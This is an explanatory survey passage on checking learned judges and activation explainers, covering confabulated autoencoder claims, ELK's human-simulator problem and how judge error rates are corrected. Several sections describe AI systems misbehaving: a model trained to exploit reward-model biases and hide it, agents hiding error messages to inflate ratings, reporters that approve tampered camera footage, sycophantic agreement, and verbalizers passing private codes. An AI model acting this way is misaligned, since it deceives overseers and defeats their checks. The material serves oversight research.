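This experiment treats the original explanation as true, which is a weakness. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that 92.6% of the claims from a released autoencoder for the same Qwen model had no support in the source text or contradicted it. Many of Denamganaï's comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which would pull the result toward 50% even if the reconstructor could distinguish true claims from false ones.

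Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, avoided the problem by testing only whether the reconstruction depends on a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Replacing 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because the method misses some claims that matter. But a separate model trained to find specific facts in the same activations also did poorly, and was about three times as accurate on the general topic. So the verbalizer may be producing false details partly because the activation doesn't contain the real ones. A more cautious verbalizer would give only the topic, but the warm-start prompt asked Claude for specific and precise features, and the verbalizer learned to write that way however little information the activation contained.

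Dingeto also built miniature autoencoders for text made from templates, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false words gave the reconstructor real information. When Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

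The paraphrase checks on the Claude autoencoders would probably miss a code like this, because an accurate French translation of "mirror" still names the wrong object that the code relies on. Denamganaï found that rewording by an outside model did little damage to the Qwen autoencoder's reconstructions, but the rewording also preserved the meaning of each claim. No one knows whether large autoencoders develop such codes. The toy versions had very few things to describe, which may have made a code easier to establish.

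### Better reconstruction, worse claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw no decline in false claims with training, even though deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. By the end of training, 78% to 84% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, the range was 76% to 93%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude models and a different LLM judge, so both results may be right.

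A claim can lack support in the text and still be true of the activation, for instance if the activation encodes a prediction of a detail that hasn't appeared yet. But many unsupported claims are inventions. One source text gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation contained "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These are all wrong, but they indicate to the reconstructor that the text is giving a person's full name and that the surname sounds something like "Grizzell". This helps explain how mostly unsupported text can be so useful. Using only the explanations, another model could pick the true continuation of a passage out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

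Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that the reconstructor must make a single guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and the explanation correctly rules out north and south. East and west are opposites, so they average to zero, just as all four directions do. The best single guess is therefore no better than before, and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and informative statement.

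Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies about halfway between north and east, it helps a lot to know that north is impossible, and the verbalizer earns a reward for having ruled it out. Lek and colleagues compared the two methods on the same three models:

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
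|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

With the new method, the explanations stayed about as informative and became somewhat more reliable, but most claims were still unsupported. The method mainly kept unsupported claims from becoming more common. Standard training had raised their share by up to about 11 percentage points, so most of them were probably already there after the warm start. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward can still favor unsupported wording, because it also compares activations and doesn't check claims against the text.

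### Whose knowledge is in the text?

Some translators answer questions about an activation, whereas an autoencoder describes whatever is in it. To train one, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (*LatentQA*, 2026) gave a language model instructions such as "be a pirate", followed by an ordinary question, and recorded its activations. They then trained a copy of the model to answer questions like "How will the assistant speak?" from the activations, often using only those from the ordinary question so that the copy couldn't just read the instruction. Another language model wrote the 16,732 questions and answers. The copy identified hidden personas more accurately than GPT-4 did from reading the conversations, by 18.7 percentage points when all the candidates were scientists.

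Activation oracles are a later version of the idea, with more varied training. They have similar weaknesses to autoencoders. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the main problems, and its improvements made the oracles only marginally more capable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's scores by 10%, and that a question gives the oracle a hint it can build a false answer around.

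These translators are language models that have learned many facts in training, so a correct answer may come from those facts rather than from the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on the LatentQA method and on an older method that needs no training. They began with a common set of questions, such as which currency a country uses. A model that saw only the text averaged 64%, the same as the LatentQA method. When they used a second model, the text-only version scored 68% and the LatentQA method 61%.

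They then taught the target model facts about invented people, which the translator could learn only from the activations. Both methods scored zero on every question. In the reverse experiment, they taught the facts only to the translator. An accurate reading of the target's activations would have scored zero, but the LatentQA method gave the taught answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. The translator had evidently picked up the person's name from the activation and supplied the attribute from what it had been taught.

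Li and colleagues didn't test natural language autoencoders, but the same thing could happen there, since the verbalizer starts out as a copy of the target model. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on fake documents about the biases of reward models, then taught it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent investigating the model found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in less than 3% without one. But the verbalizer was a copy of the same altered model, so it had also learned from the fake documents. When its explanations mentioned known biases of reward models, it may have been drawing on that training rather than on the activation. An auditor might not mind, because either way they learn something about what the model knows. The difference matters more if the explanation is supposed to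 label what the model was representing at a particular moment.

Anthropic's researchers used autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, but they try to confirm an autoencoder's explanation with independent methods before fully trusting it. They also think autoencoders take too much compute for large-scale monitoring of a model during training. Their caution fits the evidence, which supports using explanations to decide what to investigate.

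Šekrst and Geld point out that confirming a suggestion by other means is hardest in the cases that matter most, such as concealed goals, where nobody has an independent record of the truth. They propose changing the state an explanation describes, at least for a sample of claims, and checking whether the model's behavior changes as it should if the explanation is correct. They also propose that developers publish the error rate on claims people can check and treat that rate as a minimum for claims people can't check.

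### Scoring the numbers directly

A judge can score a network's activations directly instead of reading an English description of them, which avoids the problem of invented details. A standard reward model already converts a language model's final internal state into one number. But the language model produces that state by reading an answer that a person also read and judged. People cannot read and judge another system's latent reasoning, so the labels have to come from somewhere else.

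In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) used final answers to label a network's internal states. They studied Huginn-3.5B, a language model that computes 32 rounds of activations before it writes anything. The model attempted each training problem five times from different random starting points, and they labeled each attempt by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a small classifier to predict that label from the activations alone.

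The classifier's ROC-AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct attempt higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. It was close to 1.0 on grade-school math problems and about 0.8 on Python programming tasks, and the first few rounds of activations were enough for useful predictions. Some of this may come from recognizing easy problems, because the measure compares attempts at different problems as well as attempts at the same one. But the researchers also report that using the classifier as a reward model to choose among attempts significantly improved the model's answers, and recognizing easy problems wouldn't help it choose among attempts at the same problem.

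The labels come from an answer key or a program's test results, not from human judgment. Where an answer key exists, this is an advantage because nobody's taste or fatigue affects the label. But a person who could follow the reasoning might care about more than the answer. An attempt that reaches the right answer by luck, or by recalling it from training data, gets the same label as one that works it out. No answer key exists for whether a plan is honest. A classifier trained on these labels is a learned judge only in a loose sense, because it predicts a fact about the outcome rather than a person's verdict.

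The judge could also reason in its activations, which would be faster than writing out its reasons. People couldn't read those reasons, but they could still compare its verdicts with their own if it were grading readable answers. If it were grading another system's latent reasoning, the overseer would receive a score without being able to read either the judge's reasoning or the reasoning it graded.

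Researchers can get closer to human judgment by labeling states that come with readable text and hoping that the scorer also works on states without it. Donnelly and colleagues tested this for evaluation awareness. They retrained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognized a test, and not to discuss tests in its written reasoning. They used the symbol to identify which prompts the model had recognized as tests, then tried to predict it from activations recorded before it appeared.

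The researchers used ten linear probes, which score an activation by taking a weighted sum of its numbers. Six of the probes were trained on the original model's written reasoning, in which an LLM judge had marked signs of evaluation awareness. These probes therefore extended the judge's verdicts from text to activations. The researchers also tried activation oracles and 22 versions of a technique that estimates which words an activation is pushing the model toward. None of these methods reliably predicted the symbol, although the model was responding to fairly obvious cues, such as the format of a test question. The researchers did not test natural language autoencoders.

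This was a hard test in one respect, because the researchers built every method on the original model and applied it to the retrained one. Retraining can change how a model represents information. In separate experiments, Dingeto found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The activations still contained the information, and a simple conversion from the new activations to the old ones made the probes work again. Developers update their models often, so a scorer that stops working after an update is also a practical problem.

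Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model to keep chosen content readable. During training, small additional predictors estimate that content from the model's activations, and the model adjusts to make this easier. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, a new probe could then check the verbalizer's claims about that content. It scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without this training. When an adversary edited the explanations to make them false while keeping the reconstruction score high, the figure was still 95%, but it fell to 51%, about chance, for a probe on the ordinary model.

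A direct score can therefore catch some of the false statements in a translation. But Dingeto had to choose the content in advance and supply correct labels for it. That was easy for Pythia, because the content was whether certain words appeared in a text. To do the same for an intention to deceive, someone would need activations they already knew contained one.

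## Does a learned judge report what is true or what a person would say?

Developers usually have to train a judge on cases that people can label, then use it on states that no person can inspect. Even if every label is correct and the judge reproduces all of them, it may have learned either to report what is true or to predict what a person would say. Developers can't tell which from the labeled cases, because the two give different answers only where people would be wrong.

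Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem, now called ELK, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They wanted a way to train an AI system to report what it knows, including things its developers can't observe.

### The diamond in the vault

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People can watch the room through a camera, but they can't follow what the machinery is doing. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the video so far and a possible series of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. The system considers many series of actions and carries out the one whose forecast gets the best rating from a model of human evaluations. Some series of actions lead to a good video even though the diamond is gone. For example, they might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

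The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it couldn't forecast what the camera will show afterward. To extract this information, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on simple cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They then ask it about plans that nobody understands.

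The reporter is a learned judge of an unreadable state, and it could work in two ways. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in the room, the translator locates the diamond and checks whether it is on the pedestal. A human simulator takes only the actions and the forecast video from the predictor, and outputs what it predicts a person would conclude from them. If there is a convincing fake on the pedestal, the translator outputs that the diamond is gone, while the simulator outputs that it is still there. With a simulator as its reporter, the system would keep choosing plans that only look good.

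People can tell what happened in the training cases, so the simulator and the translator give the same answers and get the same score. If a person mislabels a case, the simulator copies the mistake and scores better than the translator. Christiano and colleagues mostly left labeling mistakes out of their analysis because they thought that developers had plausible ways to remove them and that the problem was hard enough with perfect labels.

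### Better labels

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for solutions through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would fail. One plausible failure is enough to reject a method, because the goal is a method that works however the predictor turns out to reason. This standard is demanding, and a method that fails it might still work on many real systems.

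The builder can start by looking for labels that a human simulator would get wrong. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results. If she exploits one of a hundred possible software flaws, she knows which one, while an observer might not think to check for it. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would then get some labels wrong, but one that simulates a very thorough observer, who checks for all hundred flaws, would get them right. Even the second reporter would miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

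AI assistants might teach people the physics, but the reporter could then simulate a better-informed person, and it would fail wherever the predictor had learned something the assistants hadn't managed to explain. Christiano and colleagues expected such gaps because ordinary training may acquire some kinds of knowledge with much less computation than explaining them to people would take. Imitative generalization might close these gaps, but the best set of background claims might not include anything like a diamond or a robber, and then people couldn't use it to answer the question they care about.

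### The proposals that won prizes

Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the ELK report, offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that the Center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. To win a prize, a proposal had to handle every counterexample the Center had listed so far. The Center then described a new counterexample for each group of winning proposals, so none of them counted as a solution.

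Most winners accepted that the labels can't separate the two reporters and looked for some other reason for training to prefer the translator:

| Proposal | Why it might favor a translator | How a bad reporter could still do well |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations | True answers are a simple way to convey useful information | It uses questions that people are unsure about to send coded information |
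| Penalize answers that change a lot when the activations change a little | A person's verdict flips suddenly once a trick is too quick for the camera | If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
| Penalize the use of many activations | A simulator needs to know what the camera shows | It can take fewer activations to work out what a person will believe than what is true |
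| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | Compression may remove what a simulator needs | The most compact summary may be a description of what a person would believe |
| Edit the predictor's state until one answer changes, then check whether the other answers still make sense | A translator's answers should change together in a sensible way | It detects the edit and simulates a person reasoning about a hypothetical case |
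| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A small update may be enough to keep an honest reporter honest | The predictor develops a new way of predicting, and simulating a person is the easier way to cover it |

The coded answers in the first row resemble the hidden dots in the map-making networks.

Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler or faster than translating the predictor's state. The Center said some of them also need other pessimistic assumptions, and the contest didn't test whether any of these assumptions hold for real networks. The winning ideas might therefore make a translator more likely, but none of them guarantees one.

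### Truthful answers and honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formulates the problem mathematically. It describes the world as a diagram of variables connected by cause and effect. An agent answering a question observes some of these variables directly, and the rest are latent for it. The people evaluating the answer have their own observed and latent variables. In eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the important variables are the ones that are latent for these people.

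A variable can be latent even when a person has all the relevant data. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its laser measurements to both an AI system and a person. Neither observes the shapes of nearby objects directly. The AI system can infer them from the measurements, but the person can't because they don't know how to interpret the measurements. Someone looking at a printout of an activation has much the same problem.

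An answer is truthful if it is true. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent itself thinks is most likely. In symbols, if the question is about a variable Y and the agent observes o, the answer y is honest when

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′,

where P_A stands for the probabilities in the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts an assistant with a 99% accuracy rate is honest when he repeats one of the assistant's rare mistakes, but he isn't truthful.

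Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent's observations determine the answer to a question, then above some level of capability the agent's best guess is always right. Its honest answers are then exactly the true ones, so it is reasonable to hope that rewarding true answers will produce an honest agent.

The evaluator who rewards an agent can only compare the agent's answer with their own best guess. An evaluation simulator is an agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess as its answer. It is called a human simulator when the evaluator is human, but an agent could equally simulate an LLM judge. A developer who uses a learned judge to label training data could therefore end up with a second model that predicts the judge's verdicts, including the wrong ones.

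### What the theorems prove

Both main theorems concern robustly capable agents, which earn the highest possible expected reward under every set of conditions considered. For example, a robustly capable weather reporter whose reward depends on the actual wind would stop relying on its wind gauge after learning that the gauge had jammed.

Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Suppose an engineer labels 900 ordinary pieces of code as correct or buggy, and gets them all right. A translator and a simulator both match all 900 labels. Now add 20 pieces with a subtle bug, such as two processes that occasionally overwrite each other's data, and suppose the engineer passes every one:

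| | Wrong according to the labels | Actually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 20 of 920 | 0 of 920 |
| Human simulator | 0 of 920 | 20 of 920 |

Training therefore favors the simulator. The simulator would also score higher on a test that used the engineer's labels, with 100% accuracy compared to the translator's 97.8%.

A mistake is learnable when the evaluator's most likely verdict, given what the agent can see, differs from the most likely truth. Suppose there are 30 overwriting bugs and the engineer passes 20 of them, with nothing in the code to indicate which. Her most likely verdict on each bug is "correct", so an agent would match her most often by always passing it. If she passes only 10, her most likely verdict is "buggy", which is true, so her mistakes give the agent no incentive to be dishonest. But if she misses the bug mainly in long files, a capable agent can learn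 to pass it there and report it in short ones.

Real training doesn't always find the best possible agent. A network might learn a simple rule for spotting bugs and never learn the engineer's blind spots, especially if they affect only 20 cases in 920. Theorem 5.1 doesn't rule this out, but it means the developer would be relying on the network not to fit the labels too well.

Theorem 5.2 covers flawless labels. In the example, this means removing the 20 subtle bugs from training, so that the engineer makes no mistakes there, although she would still miss such bugs later. A training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may still produce the simulator, which always aims to match the engineer. The proof is that on the 900 ordinary pieces, the best way to match the truth is also the best way to match her, so the simulator gets a perfect score in training. It will then approve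 the subtle bugs when they turn up in use.

The theorem doesn't show how likely this is. Its conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption of indifference, which means that, for all the developers know, training could produce either agent. But actual training methods favor some rules over others, and there is evidence that they tend to find simpler rules first. If translation is the simpler rule, developers may get an honest reporter from flawless labels. Christiano and colleagues worried that simulation would be simpler, and nobody has shown which is simpler for large models.

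The abstract claims more broadly that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent. This is right if developers know nothing else about which agent the strategy tends to produce. Experiments that train on easy cases and test on hard ones can provide some evidence about that tendency. Developers can also look beyond behavior, and many of the prize proposals did this by examining how the reporter uses the predictor's activations. Readings from natural language autoencoders might help too, if developers had good reason to trust them.

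Several other assumptions keep the mathematics manageable. The agent and the people divide the world into the same variables, which excludes AI systems that have nothing corresponding to "diamond". Friedl and colleagues note that without shared concepts it may be hard even to define an honest answer. Each question refers clearly to one variable, and the agent's answer affects only its reward. The evaluator has a correct model of the world and errs only for lack of information, whereas actual evaluators can also be confused.

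### Raters who see only part of what happened

A person who understands everything they see can still give misleading feedback if they don't see enough. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed what happens when a reward model learns from such raters. In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the rater sees only the log. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages, so the log doesn't show when an installation has failed.

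The rater has to score what she thinks happened. If o is what she sees, B(s|o) is the probability she gives to a sequence of events s, and G(s) is how good that sequence really is by her own standards, then her score is

G_obs(o) = Σ B(s|o) × G(s), summed over all s.

Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and making no attempt is worth 0. If the rater sees an error message, she gives −5. If the log is empty and she thinks there is a 10% chance that it hides a failure and a 90% chance that the agent made no attempt, she gives 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.5. After a failed installation, the agent therefore gains 4.5 points by hiding the error. An ordinary reward model learns these scores as if the rater had seen everything, and passes the incentive on to the policy.

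Lang, Foote and colleagues compared a policy that is best by the rater's scores with one that is best by true value. Unless one policy is best by both standards, the policy trained on the scores must make the rater overestimate its work more than the other does, underestimate it less, or both. They call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation, and it can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Reducing underestimation is usually good, but the agent may do it by displaying its work when it should be doing more. They call this overjustification when it lowers the true value of what the agent does.

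### Working back from what the rater believed

A rater's mistake can still reveal what she wants if we know what she believed when she made it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes gave the hand a good rating when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows the evaluators thought the hand was holding the ball can infer that they value grasping, and reward that instead.

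In Lang and Forré's model, a rater cares about certain features of an AI system's work. Each piece of work has a true amount of each feature, which may differ from the amount she believes it has. Her score is the sum of the believed amounts, each multiplied by how much she values that feature. If developers know the believed amounts, they can work out her values from her scores and then apply those values to the true amounts.

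One of their examples describes code by four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. An engineer scores four pieces of code and doesn't notice that one contains a vulnerability. She believes none of them has one, so her scores contain no information about how much she dislikes vulnerabilities. A reward function that favors vulnerabilities would fit her feedback perfectly.

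Lang and Forré then add a fifth piece, which differs from the misjudged one only in that she notices its vulnerability. Her score for this piece is enough to correct her score for the misjudged one. If she gives the misjudged piece 5 points and the new one −3, a vulnerability must be worth −8 to her, so the misjudged piece is really worth 5 − 8 = −3.

More generally, developers can recover the rater's true values if they can build the true features of every possible piece of work by adding and subtracting multiples of the features she believed she saw. This condition guarantees that the model of her beliefs is what Lang and Forré call complete, meaning that her feedback leaves no doubt about the value of any piece of work. If she never notices a feature in anything, developers can't learn its value from her scores, though they may be able to fill the gap with other knowledge about what people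 want.

This approach drops the theorems' assumption that the agent earns its reward by matching the evaluator's verdict. A developer who knew that the engineer had missed the 20 subtle bugs could correct the engineer's scores before training on them. But the developer would first have to know that the code contains a vulnerability, which is the kind of fact people hoped to learn from an honest reporter.

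Lang and Forré prove that an inexact model of the rater will still give the right answer if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can. They suggest building one from a capable language model, whose activations could stand in for the true features even if nobody knows what each activation represents. To represent the rater's beliefs, they would prompt the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or train it further to do so, and use the resulting activations. They consider this the most speculative part of the proposal, because a model can imitate a person's answers without its activations changing to match the person's beliefs. They haven't tested the proposal on a real model.

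### Telling the model who is judging

Some entrants to the ELK contest suggested training a model on verdicts from increasingly careful evaluators, each labeled with a number showing how careful the evaluator was. Developers would then have the model predict the verdict for a much higher number. The Alignment Research Center objected that the model might learn how its training data was produced, and behave badly when given a number too high for any real evaluator.

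Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. During training, each prompt includes a description of whoever is judging the answer. When the trained model is used, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data.

In their first experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on political writing that was strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative, or strongly conservative. Each training prompt named the slant. They then tested the model with a label not used in training, "UNBIASED", on 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for opposite sides of an issue. An LLM judge checked whether the model treated both sides equally well.

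| Model | Even-handed responses |
|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 49.8% |
| Trained with randomly assigned labels | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% |
| Original model, without this training | 82.0% |

The comparison with random labels shows that extra text in the prompt alone didn't cause the improvement. But the biased training had lowered the model's performance by 32 percentage points, and the correct labels recovered a little under half of that. Harris and colleagues also warn that the LLM judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the training data, which may have affected the grades.

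The second experiment tested for flattery. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for calling it wrong and s points for agreeing with the user, where s was the evaluator's suggestibility. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt expressed s as a percentage between 33% and 100%. Harris and colleagues then tested the model with the suggestibility label set to 0%.

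With correct labels, the model wrongly agreed with users 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Its average accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5%. But results varied widely between the nine runs with correct labels. In six, the model learned to respond strongly to the label, while in the other three it remained about as sycophantic as the original model.

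This was also an easier problem than ELK, where no evaluator during training would catch the most sophisticated tampering in the vault. Here, when s was below 1, which was half the time, the model got more reward for correcting the user than for agreeing. It could therefore learn from the training data to give honest corrections, and only had to extend that pattern to a stricter evaluator. Without labels, agreeing and correcting got the same average reward when the user was wrong, so training did little to stop the model from agreeing.

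Evaluation-conditioned training mainly challenges the assumption of indifference. Because the evaluators differ, a model that simulates one fixed evaluator no longer gets the best score, but a model that simulates whichever evaluator the label describes still does. Given a label for a perfect evaluator, such a model might answer truthfully, as a perfect evaluator would, or it might answer like the best evaluator its developers could realistically have had and miss whatever that evaluator would miss. Both kinds of model fit the training data equally well, so the reasoning behind Theorem 5.2 still applies. Harris and colleagues are relying on a pretrained model tending to interpret the label literally. They think this is likely to some extent, but say they are uncertain and that the problem deserves more attention.

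## How is a learned judge checked where people can still judge?

Developers can test a judge on cases that people can read before using it on states that nobody can read. If the judge does badly, there is little reason to trust it elsewhere. The test also provides error rates that developers can use to correct the judge's later verdicts. However, a good result doesn't show whether the judge reports the truth or predicts what people would say.

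Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers contain bad medical advice. An LLM judge labels 10,000 randomly chosen answers and flags 18% of them. People label a separate random sample of 400, and the judge labels those too:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People call it bad | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| People call it fine | 36 | 324 | 360 |
| Total | 72 | 328 | 400 |

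### Whose labels count?

The developer first has to decide whose verdicts the judge should match. Doctors and patients may disagree about what counts as bad advice, and a judge can't match both. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) cites a study in which annotators familiar with gang activity disagreed strongly with annotators who weren't. A judge that matched the second group would look accurate until someone from the first group checked it.

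The number of human labelers also matters. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 37 language models as judges of harmful, illegal or untruthful content. With a suitable prompt, GPT-4o and several open models with at least 32 billion parameters matched the human labels closely. But one person had labeled all 534 items, so the results can't show how often a second person would have agreed.

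Some of the "human" labels in a validation set may come from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges of code quality on 54 directories of code. Human experts had scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts had labeled the other 39. Most of the reported agreement is therefore between one model and another, which the paper acknowledges as a real weakness.

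### Agreement beyond chance

In the medical example, the judge agrees with people on 360 of the 400 answers, or 90%. A program that passed every answer without reading it would also agree on 360. Cohen's kappa separates the two:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the people would agree if the judge flagged the same share of answers at random. People call 10% of answers bad and the judge flags 18%, so by chance they would both flag 1.8% and both pass 73.8%, which makes chance agreement 75.6%. The judge's actual agreement with people is 90%, so its kappa is (0.90 − 0.756) / (1 − 0.756), or 0.59. The program that passes everything has a kappa of 0.

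Kappa also depends on how common bad answers are. This judge catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of fine ones. If half of all answers were bad, a judge with the same two rates would have a kappa of 0.80, so comparing kappas from different datasets can be misleading. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the share of bad answers the judge catches and the share of fine answers it passes. That average is 0.90 in both cases. The paper explains the measure through Youden's J, the share of bad answers caught minus the share of fine answers wrongly flagged, which is 0.80 here.

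A judge with high agreement can still rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. System A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while system B gets those 80 right and 10 more. When the judge's answers are used as the key, A scores 95 because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, and B scores 90 because it shares 10. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always happens when a judge grades systems that are right wherever it is right. The paper also reports a milder version in real data. Llama 3 70B was 79% accurate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but using its answers as the key badly scrambled the ranking of the ten best models.

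A judge with 90% agreement can overestimate or underestimate a system's score by up to 10 percentage points. If it overestimates the worse of two systems and underestimates the better one, it can rank them in the wrong order even when their true scores differ by almost 20 points. The best models often differ by only a few points, so Dorner and colleagues conclude that agreement alone would have to exceed 99% to guarantee the right order.

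### When careful people disagree

So far, each answer has had one correct label. But the criteria often allow more than one reasonable reading. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Whether a joke is toxic, for example, may depend on who tells it to whom, so a careful rater might find both "yes" and "no" defensible. Most validation studies still make raters pick one.

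Suppose 100 people rate a joke. Twenty think only "yes" is reasonable, 20 think only "no" is, and 60 would accept either. When everyone has to choose, 45 of those 60 pick "no", so "no" wins by 65 to 35 and becomes the correct label. A learned judge that rates both answers as reasonable but picks "yes" when forced to choose is then marked wrong, even though 60 of the 100 people would also accept either answer. It would have been marked right if it had rated only "no" as reasonable, a view that just 20 people share.

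The forced choices alone can't fix this because, like the comparisons that train a reward model, they don't distinguish firm views from undecided ones. An earlier draft by Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, shows that recovering people's actual views from their choices requires knowing how undecided raters choose and how often raters make mistakes through inattention.

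Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking people and judges to mark every rating they find reasonable, instead of picking only one. They compared this method with the usual forced-choice method on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. Forced choice sometimes selected a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected. With their method, the developer still has to choose what share of raters must consider "toxic" a reasonable label before the system blocks a comment.

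### Correcting the count

The judge flagged 18% of the 10,000 medical answers, but some of those flags are false alarms and some bad answers got through. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad answers that the judge flags, here 36 of 40, or 0.9. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of fine answers that it flags, here 36 of 360, or 0.1. If p is the true share of bad answers, then

observed = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR,

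which rearranges to

p = (observed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With these numbers, p = (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 10%. Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

The result depends heavily on the false positive rate. If that rate is 0.15 on the answers of interest, p is 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. At 0.18, p is zero, because false alarms would account for every flag. An error of the same size in the true positive rate matters much less. If the true positive rate is 0.85 rather than 0.90, p is 10.7%. The false positive rate matters more because most answers are fine, so a small increase in how often the judge flags them produces many more flags.

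The developer can measure both error rates for medical answers because people can read them. If the judge were assessing activations, the developer would have to use rates measured on readable cases. A difference of five percentage points between the two kinds of case would then turn a true rate of 4% into an estimate of 10%, and the developer could not detect the mistake from the judge's output. Error rates can also shift between readable datasets, for example when one contains more borderline cases.

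The rates are uncertain even without a shift. The 95% confidence interval for the true positive rate, based on 40 bad answers in the human sample, runs from about 77% to 96%. The interval for the false positive rate, based on 360 fine answers, runs from 7% to 14%. The final estimate has to account for this uncertainty.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human labels more directly. It takes the judge's average over the large set and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on the small set:

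estimate = (judge's average on N items) + (average of human label − judge label on n items).

In the example, the judge flags 18% of the 10,000 answers. It also flags 18% of the other 400, but people call 10% of those bad, so the correction is −8 percentage points and the estimated share of bad answers is 10%. This estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, provided that the 400 answers are a random sample of the same population and the human labels are correct.

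A tuned version mixes this estimate with the plain human average, giving the judge less weight when its labels are less informative. Here the best weight on the judge-assisted estimate is about 0.47. All the methods give 10%, but with different margins of error:

| Method | Approximate 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 400 human labels alone | ±2.9 |
| Correction by error rates | ±3.8 |
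| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±2.3 |

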